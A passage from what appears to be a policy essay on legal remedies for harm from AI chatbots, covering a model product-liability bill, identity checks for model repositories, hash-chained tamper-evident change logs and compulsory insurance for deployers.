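The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for harm from defective frontier models if their own conduct was a proximate cause. Distributors would include businesses that host models. The bill would also void contract terms that require other companies to indemnify the developer. The institute argues that developers control the information needed to prevent harm, yet use contracts to pass liability to businesses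 that cannot properly test the models.

The bill would largely reverse the component-maker rule. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, nor would a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. A provider of open weights could therefore be liable for fine-tuning it did not know about. That would give it a strong reason to build in safeguards, but also to stop releasing weights. The bill might not help the saver, because it leaves each state's existing product-liability doctrines in place, presumably including the economic-loss rule. No state appears to have enacted it.

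A narrower rule would require repositories to verify who uploads a model and to act on specific complaints. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, already requires online marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of high-volume sellers of physical goods. A similar rule for models would help most when the uploader is anonymous, and it would not require the repository to judge whether a model is truthful.

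Such a rule would have drawbacks. Many legitimate researchers publish under pseudonyms, small repositories would have to handle sensitive identity documents, and a determined fraudster could use a false identity or a foreign site. A reasonable compromise might be to verify only uploaders whose models reach a certain number of downloads or whose files businesses use commercially. US law does not appear to impose either duty on model repositories.

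### Tamper-evident records

Better records would make it easier to tell an innocent deployer from a dishonest one. One method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. Each time someone changes the model, its training data or its instructions, the company records what changed and who approved it, then calculates

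hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the code from the previous entry and H is the hash function. Because each code depends on the one before it, anyone who rewrites an old entry changes every later code. If the company regularly sends the latest code to an outside party, it cannot rewrite its history without leaving a mismatch.

For the savings assistant, such a log could help an honest company prove that a contractor or employee had acted alone in changing the fee.

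The log cannot show whether an entry was true when someone made it. A dishonest manager could record the false fee as a "price update", and a company that downloads a stranger's model would have no reliable history from before the download. Storing every version of a large model is expensive, and training data can contain trade secrets or personal information. The company could reduce both problems by keeping the files itself and giving the outside party only the codes.

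The Future of Life Institute's model bill is simpler. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could presume that missing records were unfavourable to the developer. The records would not need to be in a tamper-evident format, and the duty to keep them would not apply to an ordinary deployer such as the financial company.

### Compulsory insurance

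Even a well-designed liability rule does not help a saver misled by a chatbot if the deployer cannot pay compensation. Most countries address the same problem among drivers by requiring them to carry insurance. An insurer might also require a deployer to test its chatbot on each subject before it issues a policy.

The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems in October 2020, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out this requirement and provided only for a later review of the question. Even the Parliament's proposal would probably not have covered the savings assistant, which is unlikely to be high-risk.

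Insurers would struggle to price the risk because losses from AI may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of causing $400,000 in losses. If the losses are independent, insurers can expect about ten claims a year, totalling $4 million, or $4,000 per deployer. If all 1,000 use the same doctored model, the expected annual total is the same, but all of them could cause losses in the same year, totalling $400 million. Many insurers are moving away from the risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

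Insurance works worst when the deployer ordered the deception, because policies normally exclude deliberate fraud. A law could require the insurer to pay victims first and then recover the money from the deployer, as some motor-insurance laws do. This would compensate victims, but honest deployers would partly pay for dishonest ones through their premiums. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general insurance requirement for chatbots.
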